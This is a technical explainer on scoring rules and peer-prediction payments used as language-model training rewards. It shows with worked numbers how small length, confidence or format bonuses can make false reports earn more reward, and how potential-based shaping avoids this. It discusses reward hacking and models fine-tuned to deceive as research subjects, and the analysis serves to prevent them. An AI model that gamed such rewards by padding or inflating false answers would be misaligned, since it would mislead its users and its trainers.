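# When shaping rewards outweigh the incentive to report truthfully

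## Reports, training rewards and the truthfulness margin

A truthful mechanism is a rule for rewarding reports under which an agent gets the highest reward, on average, by reporting what it privately knows or believes. Economists and computer scientists developed such rules for people whose reports are hard to check, such as buyers who review a plumber or students who grade one another's essays. The same rules can supply the reward for training a language model, which is useful when there is no answer key. But developers usually add other terms to the reward, for length, format or closeness to an earlier version of the model, and train the model on the sum. If the mechanism's reward for the truth is only a few hundredths of a point higher than for a falsehood, an added term of ordinary size can give the falsehood a higher total reward.

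### The report and its payment

The agent starts with private information, which may be a signal it has observed, an answer it has worked out, or a degree of belief. Its report is what it states about that information. A report is truthful if it matches the private information, even if that information is wrong. The mechanism turns the report into a payment. Proper scoring rules are a family of mechanisms that set the payment for a stated probability once the outcome is known, and the agent's expected payment is highest when it states the probability it actually holds. When nobody can check the answer, peer prediction sets the payment based on how the report relates to other agents' reports.

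The running example is a small case of peer prediction. The answer to a question is yes or no with equal probability. Two agents each see a signal that is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. One agent, the peer, always reports its signal honestly. The mechanism pays the other agent 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they differ.

Suppose the agent sees "yes". The true answer is then yes with probability 0.6, in which case the peer also sees "yes" with probability 0.6. The true answer is no with probability 0.4, in which case the peer sees "yes" with probability 0.4. The peer therefore reports "yes" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the agent earns 0.52 on average by reporting "yes" and 0.48 by reporting "no". The same figures hold, with the labels swapped, for an agent that sees "no". The truthfulness margin is the expected payment for the truthful report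 minus the expected payment for a given false one, which here is 0.04. If several false reports are possible, the margin refers to the one with the highest expected payment unless the text names another.

This payment rule is called output agreement. According to *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), an agent that observes x and reports y can expect to earn Pr[y|x], the probability that an honest peer has observed y. Truthful reporting therefore earns the most whenever the agent's own signal is also its best guess about the peer's signal, which is only just the case here, at 0.52 against 0.48.

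The 0.04 margin depends on two assumptions, both of which Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) examine in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*. The first is that the peer is honest. If the peer answers "yes" whatever it sees, an agent with a "no" signal earns 1 by lying and nothing by telling the truth. A group that always gives the same answer is therefore in equilibrium, since no member gains by deviating. The second assumption is that the signals are as coarse as the reports. In one of the paper's examples, agents observe a quality score on a continuous scale and must report "high" if it exceeds 0.1. An agent that observes 0.11 believes there is about a 48% chance that its peer's score is above 0.1, so reporting "low" has the higher expected reward even with no term added to the reward.

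Assuming that the peer is honest is a stronger assumption when the peer is also learning, because every change in its behaviour changes the margin. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) proved in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* that "no regret" does not guarantee truthful reports. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, it does about as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have done. For a related mechanism, correlated agreement, they proved that agents using a family of learning rules converge either on telling the truth or on both reporting the opposite of what they see. The two-agent example avoids these complications by keeping the peer fixed and training only one agent.

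### Training a policy on the payment

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and training shifts probability toward actions that earn more reward. A language model is a policy that writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time, but the reward usually arrives once, for the finished response. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the setting as a contextual bandit, a single choice among complete responses to a prompt. In the two-agent example, the prompt contains the signal and the response contains the report.

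The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the basic objective as the average reward over all possible responses, weighted by each response's probability. This average is largest when all the probability is on the response with the highest reward, so a policy that maximises the matching payment alone will always tell the truth, and would still do so if the margin were 0.0001 instead of 0.04. Expected payment is the right measure only while training treats reward linearly. Peer-prediction guarantees depend on the same assumption, as Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, and some training algorithms rescale rewards in ways that violate it.

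Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, trained a language model in this way. Each participating model has a personal answer, which it either reports unchanged or changes before reporting. Its score is how much its report helps a separate "expert" model predict the other participants' answers. The researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question as training pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model that earlier fine-tuning had made deceptive recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. They also prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and the one with the highest payoff, provided that all agents share the same prior beliefs and receive these scores as their payoffs. The theorem does not cover payoffs that combine the score with something else.

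Most language-model training also uses a regulariser, a term that keeps the model from changing too much. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the general form as a reward minus a coefficient times the regulariser. The most common regulariser is a KL penalty, which penalises the model for diverging from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Some developers add another term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well.

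Developers also add shaping rewards like these to rewards for accuracy. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a factuality reward combined with a general quality score, a format term that is 0 or −1, and a length penalty between 0 and −1. *Magistral* (2025) gives the exact reward sizes for the first reasoning model from Mistral, a French AI company. A response gets 0.1 for using the required format, another 0.9 for a correct answer, and 0.1 for consistently using one language, and it loses up to 0.1 for excessive length. Mistral dropped the KL penalty.

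### When an added term reverses the preference

Let T be an added term and w its weight in the sum. The truthful report earns 0.52 + w·T(truth) in total and the lie earns 0.48 + w·T(lie). The lie comes out ahead when

w × [T(lie) − T(truth)] > 0.04,

and for any other pair of reports the right-hand side is the margin between them. This change, after which a false report has the higher total, is a reversal. Only the difference in T between the two reports matters. A format bonus of 0.1 that both reports earn leaves their order untouched, however large it is beside the margin.

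If training adds a bonus of 0.001 per token, a truthful response of 100 tokens earns 0.52 + 0.10 = 0.62. A false response of 140 tokens earns the same total, 0.48 + 0.14 = 0.62. Any false response more than 40 tokens (about two sentences) longer than the truthful one therefore earns a higher total.

The calculation assumes that the false report is longer than the truthful one. If the policy can pad both equally, the length bonus cancels. The bonus can make lying optimal only if the false report can earn more of it than the truthful report can, for example because the policy can add a supporting story to a fabricated answer but has little to add to an honest one. During training, average lengths matter instead. If the policy's false responses are currently longer on average, they earn a larger bonus.

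Work on online reviews used the same inequality well before anyone trained language models on peer prediction. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) required honest reporting to pay more than lying by a margin Λ, which the designer chooses to offset any outside gain a reviewer might get from a false review. In their example, Alice reviews a plumber and is paid only if her review matches another customer's. She gets $1.54 for a matching positive review and $2.62 for a matching negative one. After good work, she expects a "good" review to match with probability 0.87, so honesty earns her about $1.34 and lying about $0.34. After bad work, the figures are about $1.60 and $0.60. Honesty pays $1 more in both cases, so an outside benefit of more than $1 would make lying more profitable. *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2012) applies the same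 requirement to its payments, with a separate allowance for the agent's outside incentive to lie.

A developer who trains a model writes the added reward terms and can compare them directly with the margin, whereas the designer of a review site has to guess at the outside benefit. In Mistral's scheme, the added terms are too small to outweigh correctness among responses in the correct format. A right answer that mixes languages and runs far too long still earns 0.9, while a wrong answer that collects every bonus earns 0.2. If a developer kept those terms but replaced the correctness check with the matching payment from the two-agent example, at the same weight of 0.9, the expected advantage of telling the truth would fall from 0.9 to 0.036. Either the language bonus or the length penalty alone could then outweigh it.

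### Ranking and direction

Saying that a trained policy "prefers" the truth can mean either that it gives the truthful report more probability than a false one (ranking) or that the truthful report has become more probable than it was under the starting policy (direction).

Training can move a policy toward one report while the other still ranks first. If training raises the share of truthful reports from 10% to 30%, the policy moves toward the truth, but the lie is still more likely. If a length bonus lowers that share from 90% to 70%, the policy moves toward the lie, but the truth is still more likely. Checking only the model's most likely answer would show no change in either case.

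A similar distinction arises in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) separated two measures of success. Reward accuracy measures how often the preferred response has gained more than the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Ranking accuracy measures how often the trained model gives the preferred response the higher probability. They argued that ranking accuracy matters more in practice, because users receive samples from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference.

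### The optimum and what training reaches

Chen and colleagues also calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect optimisation would have achieved. For Tulu-2-DPO-7B, the median across a range of penalty strengths was 99%, while the actual accuracy was 42%. Part of that gap may reflect length, since longer texts have lower probabilities, but with a correction for length the figures were still 97% and 53%. The optimum of an objective is therefore a poor guide to where a particular training run ends.

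The gap matters especially for small margins, because they are slow to learn. Consider a policy that holds one adjustable number for each report and converts the numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, the setting that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analyse. If p is the probability of the truth, each step of the basic policy-gradient method widens the gap between the two numbers by

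2 × learning rate × p(1 − p) × margin.

With a learning rate of 1, exact expected payments and a margin of 0.04, a policy that starts truthful 10% of the time needs about 167 steps to reach 50%. If it starts at 1%, it needs about 1,350. With a margin of 0.9, it gets from 10% to 50% in 8 steps. If training at the small margin starts at 10% and stops after 100 steps, the policy still lies more than half the time, even though no term was added to the reward and the optimal policy is fully truthful.

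Wang and colleagues proved that the remaining shortfall in reward shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of steps, so the policy approaches the optimum but never reaches it. A bad start can delay training even longer when there are more possible reports. They proved that if the best of K actions starts with a small probability x, the standard method can stay near worse actions for on the order of 1/x^(K−1) steps. With three possible reports and x at 1%, that is on the order of 10,000 steps.

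Real training is noisy because each response earns 1 or 0, rather than an average reward such as 0.52. It takes about 1,250 samples of each report before a difference of 0.04 is two standard errors from zero. A length bonus doesn't have this noise, because the token count of a response is exact. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves an upper bound on the error of noisy training that grows with one over the square of the reward gap. The bound is about 500 times larger for a gap of 0.04 than for a gap of 0.9, though actual runs may do better than the bound.

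In experiments on language models, learning also depended on the starting probability. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started near 0.5% never did. Size could explain that difference, but the researchers also changed the starting probability deliberately. Models first taught the quotation learned quickly, while those in which it had been suppressed failed to learn it.

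A policy that still lies at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of a reversal, since it may just have started far from truthful reporting and run out of training steps. A truthful policy is equally weak evidence that the added terms are harmless, because a short run can end before the policy has moved far toward lying.

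## How large the truthfulness margin is and what overturns it

The two-agent example has a single margin, 0.04, because the agent can misreport in only one way. An agent that reports a probability can misstate its belief by one percentage point or by fifty, and the margin depends on the size of the misstatement. For small misstatements, the margin is so small that almost any term added to the reward changes the report, though often only slightly.

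### Margins of the quadratic and log scores

Suppose a model answers a question and then states the probability that its answer is correct. It believes this probability is p and reports q. The quadratic score, also known as the Brier score, pays 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and 1 − q² if it is wrong. The model's expected payment is

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q = p. The truthfulness margin is therefore (q − p)², the square of the misreport.

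The log score pays ln q if the answer is correct and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. It is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models to predict text, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Its margin is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the KL divergence between the believed and the reported probabilities. For small errors this is close to (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so here too halving the error cuts the margin to about a quarter. For a model that believes its answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the margins are:

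| Reported probability | Quadratic margin | Log margin |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.0001 | 0.00024 |
| 75% | 0.0025 | 0.0064 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.09 | infinite |

Under the quadratic score, overstating confidence by 20 percentage points lowers the expected score by 0.04, as much as lying about the signal does in the two-agent example. Overstating it by one percentage point lowers the expected score by 0.0001, which is 1/400 as much.

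Published versions of these scores differ in scale, which matters when another term is added to the payment. With two outcomes, the quadratic score that Oesterheld and colleagues use has a margin of 2(q − p)², so an added term of the same weight has half the effect it would have with a margin of (q − p)². Versions can also differ in sign. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work treats a lower score as better.

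All proper scoring rules share this flatness near the truth. Each rule has a convex curve G, where G(p) is the expected payment for truthfully reporting a belief p. If an agent believes p but reports q, its expected payment is the height, at p, of the line that touches the curve at q. The margin is the gap at p between the curve and that line, called a Bregman divergence, which Ovcharov surveys in *Proper scoring rules and Bregman divergence*. For every belief strictly between 0 and 1, as q approaches p, the gap shrinks faster than the distance between p and q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if the truthful report is the only best one, but even under such a rule a slightly false report can be almost as good.

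### A reward for stated confidence

Suppose the training objective also pays w per unit of stated confidence, perhaps because a reward model favours answers that sound sure. Under the quadratic score, the part of the total that depends on the report is

−(q − p)² + wq,

which is highest at q = p + w/2. With w = 0.1, a model that believes 70% reports 75%. It gives up 0.0025 of its score and collects an extra 0.005. With w = 0.002 it reports 70.1%. There is no safe threshold below which the reward has no effect, because the first small step away from the truth costs almost nothing while the reward grows in proportion to the step.

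Such a shift does limited damage as long as it is uniform, because anyone who knows w can recover the belief by subtracting w/2 from the report. But reports can't exceed 100%, so different beliefs that the shift pushes to that limit all produce the same report. With w = 0.1, every belief of 95% or more is reported as 100%, and with w = 2, every belief is reported as 100%.

The log score limits this inflation better near certainty. The best report q for a belief p satisfies q − p = wq(1 − q), so with w = 0.1 a belief of 70% is reported as 72.0% and a belief of 95% as 95.4%. The best report reaches 100% only if the model is already certain.

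Restricting reports to whole percentages creates a threshold for w when the belief is also a whole percentage. If the belief is 70%, reporting 71% lowers the expected quadratic score by 0.0001 and adds 0.01w in reward, so it raises the total only if w exceeds 0.01. With steps of ten points and a belief that is a multiple of ten, the threshold is 0.1. Beliefs that fall between steps can have a much lower threshold. A model with a belief of 70.4% would truthfully round to 70%, but reporting 71% gives a higher expected total once w exceeds 0.002. If beliefs are spread evenly, setting w to 0.002 changes about one whole-percentage report in ten by a full point, and the average shift is w/2, the same as without rounding.

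### Strong truthfulness

Fiat, Karlin and colleagues (2018), in *Approaching Utopia*, turned the idea of a margin that grows with the lie into a general definition. They consider a buyer with a private value v for an item. The buyer bids b, and the mechanism sets a probability of receiving the item and a payment. The mechanism is c-strongly truthful if, for every v and b, bidding b instead of v costs the buyer at least

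½ c (b − v)².

By the same definition, the quadratic score has c = 2. The log score has c = 4, because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4.

They proved that a mechanism is c-strongly truthful exactly when u(v), the buyer's utility from bidding its true value v, is a c-strongly convex function of v. The slope of u at v is the probability of receiving the item. A buyer with value v who bids b receives the item as often as a buyer whose true value is b, and pays the same, but values the item v − b more. Its utility is therefore u(b) plus the slope at b times (v − b), which is the height at v of the tangent to u at b. The buyer's loss from lying is again the gap between a curve and a line, and strong convexity with constant c means that this gap is always at least ½c(b − v)².

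The equivalence limits how large c can be. Strong convexity requires the slope of u to rise by at least c for each unit of value. The slope is a probability, so it can rise by at most 1 as values go from L to H, and c cannot exceed 1/(H − L). A linear mechanism reaches this maximum by giving the buyer the item with probability (b − L)/(H − L). It can be run by drawing a price at random from the range and selling at that price if the bid is higher. When values run from $0 to $10, the maximum c is 0.1, so the best possible guarantee is that a bid $1 away from the truth costs the buyer at least 5 cents. If values have no upper limit, no mechanism has a positive c, so Fiat and colleagues instead measure the lie as a fraction of the true value.

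The linear mechanism is the auction version of the quadratic score, and c has a ceiling for scoring rules too. For a scoring rule, the slope of the curve G is the payment if the answer is correct minus the payment if it is wrong. If all payments lie between 0 and 1, this difference can rise by at most 2 as the belief goes from 0 to 1, so the quadratic score's c of 2 is the highest possible in that range. A developer who wants a larger guarantee has to raise the payments or use an unbounded score such as the log score.

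Fiat and colleagues wanted strong truthfulness for auctions in which bidders care about each other's results. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A slightly spiteful losing bidder can bid just below the winner and wipe out the winner's profit at no cost. In the model, each bidder maximises its own utility plus γ times the utility of every other bidder. γ is negative for spite and positive for altruism, and it can differ between pairs of bidders.

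Their auction usually runs VCG, a generalisation of the second-price auction. With a small probability δ, it instead picks one of the n bidders at random and applies the linear mechanism to that bidder alone. If values lie between 0 and 1, a bid that is wrong by η then costs at least δη²/(2n) on average. What the bidder can gain by helping or hurting others is at most 2(1 − δ)(n − 1)γη, with γ now standing for the largest spite or altruism. The gain grows in proportion to η and the cost with its square, so the cost is larger for any η above

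4(1 − δ)n²γ/δ.

Bidding further from the truth than this is worse for a bidder than bidding truthfully, whatever the others do. Each bidder's own utility is then at least (1 − δ) times what it would be in an ordinary VCG auction with truthful bidders, minus ε, provided that γ is below εδ/(8(1 − δ)²n³). With ten bidders and both δ and ε at 0.1, the limit on γ is about 1.5 millionths, so the guarantee requires that no bidder be willing to give up more than about $1.50 to make a rival lose $1 million. The paper acknowledges that the limit is extremely small and leaves open whether another mechanism could do better.

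### How far an added term can move a report

The same comparison applies to a training objective. Let L be the most that the added term, including its weight, can change per unit of report. A misreport of size d gains at most Ld and costs at least ½cd². It can beat the truth only if d is less than

2L/c,

so the added term cannot move the report any further than that. For the confidence reward and the quadratic score, L = w and c = 2, so the bound is w, twice the actual shift.

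The factor of two comes from comparing the misreport only with the truth. The best report must also earn at least as much total reward as slightly smaller misreports. With a smooth scoring rule, reducing a misreport of size d raises the expected score at a rate of at least cd and lowers the added reward at a rate of at most L. The best report is therefore within L/c of the truth, and L/c is exactly w/2 for the quadratic score.

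Even without an added term, the best report can differ from the forecaster's belief if the report affects the outcome it predicts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. A proper score then rewards the forecaster for steering events toward outcomes that are easier to predict. They bound the gap between the best report and the resulting belief by a similar ratio, which is how strongly the report influences the outcome times the steepest slope of G, divided by the strong-convexity constant. In their simulations with the quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. They could design scoring rules that made the gap arbitrarily small for two outcomes, but proved that this is impossible for three or more.

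Fining misreports does not remove the problem if small ones usually go undetected. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an audit whose expected fine is a Bregman divergence between the report and the truth. This fine makes large lies more expensive, but it too barely increases for small ones.

Some added terms jump, so their slope has no limit. Suppose training adds a bonus B for any stated confidence of 80% or more. The bonus can move a report by up to √(2B/c), which is √B for the quadratic score. A bonus of 0.01 is enough to raise the report to 80% for any belief between 70% and 80%. A reward of 0.01 per unit of confidence would move the same reports by half a percentage point.

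Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied forecasters with a stake in the decisions their forecasts inform. A mayor will hold a ceremony in a park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall owned by a relative of the weather forecaster. Suppose she rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, and the rental is worth 0.01 to the forecaster. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who believes the chance is 45% loses only about 0.0025 by reporting just over 50%, and will do so. One who believes it is 30% would lose 0.04, which is more than the rental is worth, and so reports honestly.

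If the mayor knows the forecaster's interest exactly, she can subtract it from the payment. Boutilier proved that if she knows it only to within δ, the forecaster's best report stays within √(4δ/m) of the truth, where m is the strong-convexity constant of G. Because of the square root, estimating the interest a hundred times more precisely tightens the bound only tenfold.

### Peer prediction with weakly correlated signals

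When the report is a signal instead of a probability, the margin depends on how well the signal predicts what the peer will say. If both agents in the running example are right with probability a, their signals match with probability a² + (1 − a)². The matching payment has a margin of twice this probability minus 1, which simplifies to

(2a − 1)².

This margin is also the correlation between the two signals. If the agents have different accuracies a and b, the margin is (2a − 1)(2b − 1). An agent that is right 60% of the time therefore has a margin of only 0.16, even when its peer is right 90% of the time.

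Other payments can shrink faster. The original peer-prediction method, from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), applies a proper scoring rule to the prediction that one rater's report implies about another's. Qiu and colleagues use a log version, in which the agent's payment is the increase in the expert's log probability for the peer's answer after the expert sees the agent's report.

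In the running example, the expert starts at 50% and moves to 52% for the answer that the agent reports. The agent earns ln(0.52/0.50), or about 0.039, if the peer gives that answer and loses about 0.041 if it does not. The truthful report matches 52% of the time and the lie 48%, so the margin is 0.04 × 0.080, or 0.0032. The margins at other accuracies are:

| Accuracy of both agents | Margin, matching payment | Margin, log payment |
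|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.0032 |
| 55% | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

The matching margin equals the correlation, while the log margin is about twice the square of the correlation when signals are weak. The log margin shrinks faster because a weaker correlation both makes truthful reports match less often and reduces the log payment for a match. If the agents are right 60% of the time, an added term that favours the lie by 0.01 reverses the preference under the log payment but not under the matching payment. A developer can multiply either payment by a constant, but has to do so before choosing the weights of the other terms.

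### Training on peer-prediction scores

Qiu and colleagues add up the log payment over every other participant and every expert. Their proof shows that the margin is a sum of KL divergences, each comparing an expert's prediction of another participant's answer after seeing the honest report with its prediction after seeing the altered one. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so honesty is never worse than lying when the others are honest. But the divergences can be zero or nearly zero, and the theorem gives no positive minimum for the margin.

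This may explain why weak experts distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones better than strong experts did. An expert that can solve a question itself needs the report less, so an honest report and a false one change its prediction by similar amounts. The pattern is uneven, though. Across 36 combinations of expert and participant, the honest copy of a model scored higher than the deceptive copy of the same model on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the combination.

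To relax the theorem's assumption of shared prior beliefs, Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is an approximate equilibrium if the agents' priors come from a common distribution and there are enough agents. "Approximate" means that an agent may still gain up to ε by lying. With probability 1 − δ, the result holds when the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

(16K/ε) × log(K/ε + A/δ),

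where A is the number of possible answers. K combines two limits, one on how strongly one participant's answer can be associated with another's and one on how far the agents' priors can differ. If K is 2, there are four possible answers and δ is 0.05, keeping ε down to 0.04 takes about 3,900 participants and as many experts. Even then, the guarantee provides no positive margin to compare with an added term, since the lie may already pay slightly more.

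The training experiment, in which a deceptive model recovered most of its truthfulness, was far smaller than this. It used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and a single expert. The questions covered 85 subject areas. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They fine-tuned the model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs. The DPO training worked better than training on grades from a model that judged the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the expert. It had little effect on a Llama model that had not been made deceptive.

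The result may have depended on three of the four participants being honest. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the four participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty still scored higher overall when the researchers compared each participant's score with the score it would have received by switching between honesty and deception.

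The experiment shows that the scores put enough answers in the right order. It gives less evidence about the size of the margin, because DPO learns only which answer in a pair scored higher. A pair with scores 0.001 apart counts as much as a pair with scores 5 apart. If the truthful answer scores 0.001 higher in every pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the model separates the two answers further, so a tiny but consistent margin can have a large effect.

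Pairs can also favour the wrong report. Suppose a deceptive strategy scores 0.1 more than honesty on nine questions out of ten and 2 less on the tenth. Honesty then earns 0.11 more per question on average, yet deception wins 90% of the pairs. Log payments can produce this pattern because they have no lower limit. The equilibrium theorem is about average scores, so it does not rule this out.

Any term a developer adds before ranking the answers also has an effect out of proportion to its size. If a length bonus raises one answer's score by 0.01 relative to the other's, it reverses the ranking in every pair where the other answer led by less than 0.01, and each reversed pair counts in full.

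### When two rewards never disagree

The thresholds so far compare one report with another, but a trained policy spreads its probability over many responses. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when two reward functions agree about whole policies. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, where a tie under either function does not count. They proved that if two reward functions are unhackable over all policies, then either they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value.

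Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the responses, so for each reward function, expected reward rises fastest when the probabilities change in one fixed direction. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the probabilities raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other.

As reward functions, the mechanism's expected payment and the full training objective rank all policies identically only if the added term is a multiple of the expected payment, plus an amount that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Any other added term, however small its weight, makes them rank some pair of policies differently.

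A third response in the running example shows this. The agent can give the plain truth for a payment of 0.52, the padded truth for the same payment plus a length bonus of 0.001, or an unpadded lie for 0.48. Suppose one policy always gives the plain truth, and another gives the padded truth 99% of the time and lies 1% of the time. The mechanism's payment is higher for the first policy, 0.52 against 0.5196, but the total with the length bonus is higher for the second, about 0.5206 against 0.52. The best policy under the total is still fully truthful, since it always gives the padded truth. So the disagreement that Skalse and colleagues describe is a weaker condition than a reversal and can occur without one.

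The disagreement remains even among good policies. The theorem also holds for policies within any fixed distance of the highest reward and for nearly deterministic policies. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a summary posted on the AI Alignment Forum by one of the paper's authors, adds policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. Keeping a model near its reference policy is therefore not enough to make the two rewards agree.

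The exception is a finite set of policies. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any of three rooms, and its owner values all three equally. A reward for cleaning just the attic and the bedroom never contradicts the owner's preferences. A reward for cleaning just the attic does, because it favours cleaning only the attic over cleaning the other two rooms. Whole percentages created a threshold for the same reason, which is that a finite number of alternatives leaves gaps that a small enough term cannot close.

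According to the forum summary, this exception is unlikely to help much in practice, because it mostly reflects that one can change a reward function very slightly without reordering a finite list. The objection is fair for someone who hopes to replace a complicated goal with a simple one. But a developer who adds a small term to a truthful payment is making this kind of slight change, and wants to know how large the term can be before the order changes.

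Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it treats a trivial disagreement like a serious one and ignores how likely training is to reach the policies involved. They suggest counting only disagreements in which the true reward differs by more than some chosen amount. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead requires only that the training reward correlate with the true reward under a starting policy. Optimising the training reward minus a regularisation term then guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward.

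Suppose an added term, including its weight, differs by at most B between any two responses to the same prompt. The policy with the highest total then loses at most B of the mechanism's expected payment on that prompt, because the added term can't make up for a larger loss. A lie can therefore have the highest total only on prompts where the truthfulness margin is at most B. If B is 0.01, the truthful report in the two-agent example at 60% accuracy is safe under the matching payment, where the margin is 0.04, but not under the log payment, where it is 0.0032. A training set usually mixes easy and hard questions, so the same added term can leave the preferred report unchanged on most of them and reverse it on those where the agents' signals are least correlated.

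## Potential-based shaping, which leaves the preferred report unchanged

An added term cannot make a lie the best report if it varies between responses by less than the truthfulness margin. That limit is tight where the margin is 0.0032. Potential-based shaping is safe at any size because it adds reward for reaching intermediate states and later subtracts the same amounts, so every response to a prompt gets the same total from it. Reinforcement learning researchers use it to speed up learning without changing what the agent should end up doing.

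### Payments that cancel

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), illustrates the problem with a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for riding toward the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point.

In Klassen's smaller version, each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If each move toward the goal also earns a bonus of 3, one step forward and one step back together give 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough gets more reward than one that finishes. Subtracting 3 for each move away from the goal fixes this, because the round trip then totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

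Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this a general method. Each state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. A move from state s to state s′ earns an added reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ now stands for the discount factor, which is how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. They proved that the optimal policies with this added reward are the same as those without it, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

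The proof is a cancellation. If a response passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))].

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and with the same discount. The sum is therefore

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential of every final state is zero, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). For example, with γ = 1 and potentials of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the shaping rewards are 0.3, −0.4 and −0.1, which add up to −0.2. Since s₀ is the prompt, all responses to it get the same addition, and a margin of 0.04 between two responses stays 0.04.

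The same holds for averages over responses. Klassen notes that shaping lowers the value of a state s by Φ(s) under every policy, so it preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. It therefore meets Skalse and colleagues' strict condition that two reward functions rank all policies identically.

### What the necessity result rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward is not potential-based, there is some combination of original reward and probabilities of moving between states for which no policy that is optimal with the added reward is optimal without it.

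The converse is easy to prove for a single report. If an added term gives the lie d more reward than the truth on some prompt, it reverses the preference for truth in any mechanism whose margin on that prompt is positive but smaller than d. Such a mechanism can be found for every d above zero because one can choose it after seeing the added term.

A developer is in the opposite position, because the mechanism and the prompts are already in place when they choose the added term. A term that favours the lie by 0.01 is not potential-based, but the truth still stays ahead under the matching payment, which has a margin of 0.04. More generally, the notes *Inverse RL* state that a larger class of added rewards may be harmless once the transitions and the original reward are fixed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by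 describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

The necessity result matters most to a developer who does not know the margins. Such a developer can use a potential-based term without comparing it with the margin, but would have to make that comparison for any other term on every prompt where the term favours a false report.

### A length bonus that the policy pays back

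Here c is now a bonus per token, so a plain length bonus adds c times the number of tokens. The potential-based version gives each unfinished response a potential of c times its length so far, and each finished response a potential of zero. With no discounting, each token except the last receives c, as under the plain bonus. The last token receives a penalty equal to the total of those earlier bonuses.

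The table compares the two for a truthful response of 100 tokens and a false one of 150, with c = 0.001 and the matching payment from the two-agent example.

| | Truthful, 100 tokens | False, 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment | 0.520 | 0.480 |
| Plain length bonus | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| **Total with plain bonus** | **0.620** | **0.630** |
| Shaping reward before the last token | 0.099 | 0.149 |
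| Shaping reward on the last token | −0.099 | −0.149 |
| **Total with shaping** | **0.520** | **0.480** |

The final deduction cancels the earlier shaping rewards only if the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the rest of training. Suppose training discounts rewards by 1% per token but the shaping term has no discount. The deduction then counts for less than the increments it should cancel. The 100-token response keeps about 0.026 and the 150-token response about 0.044, which restores part of the length bonus.

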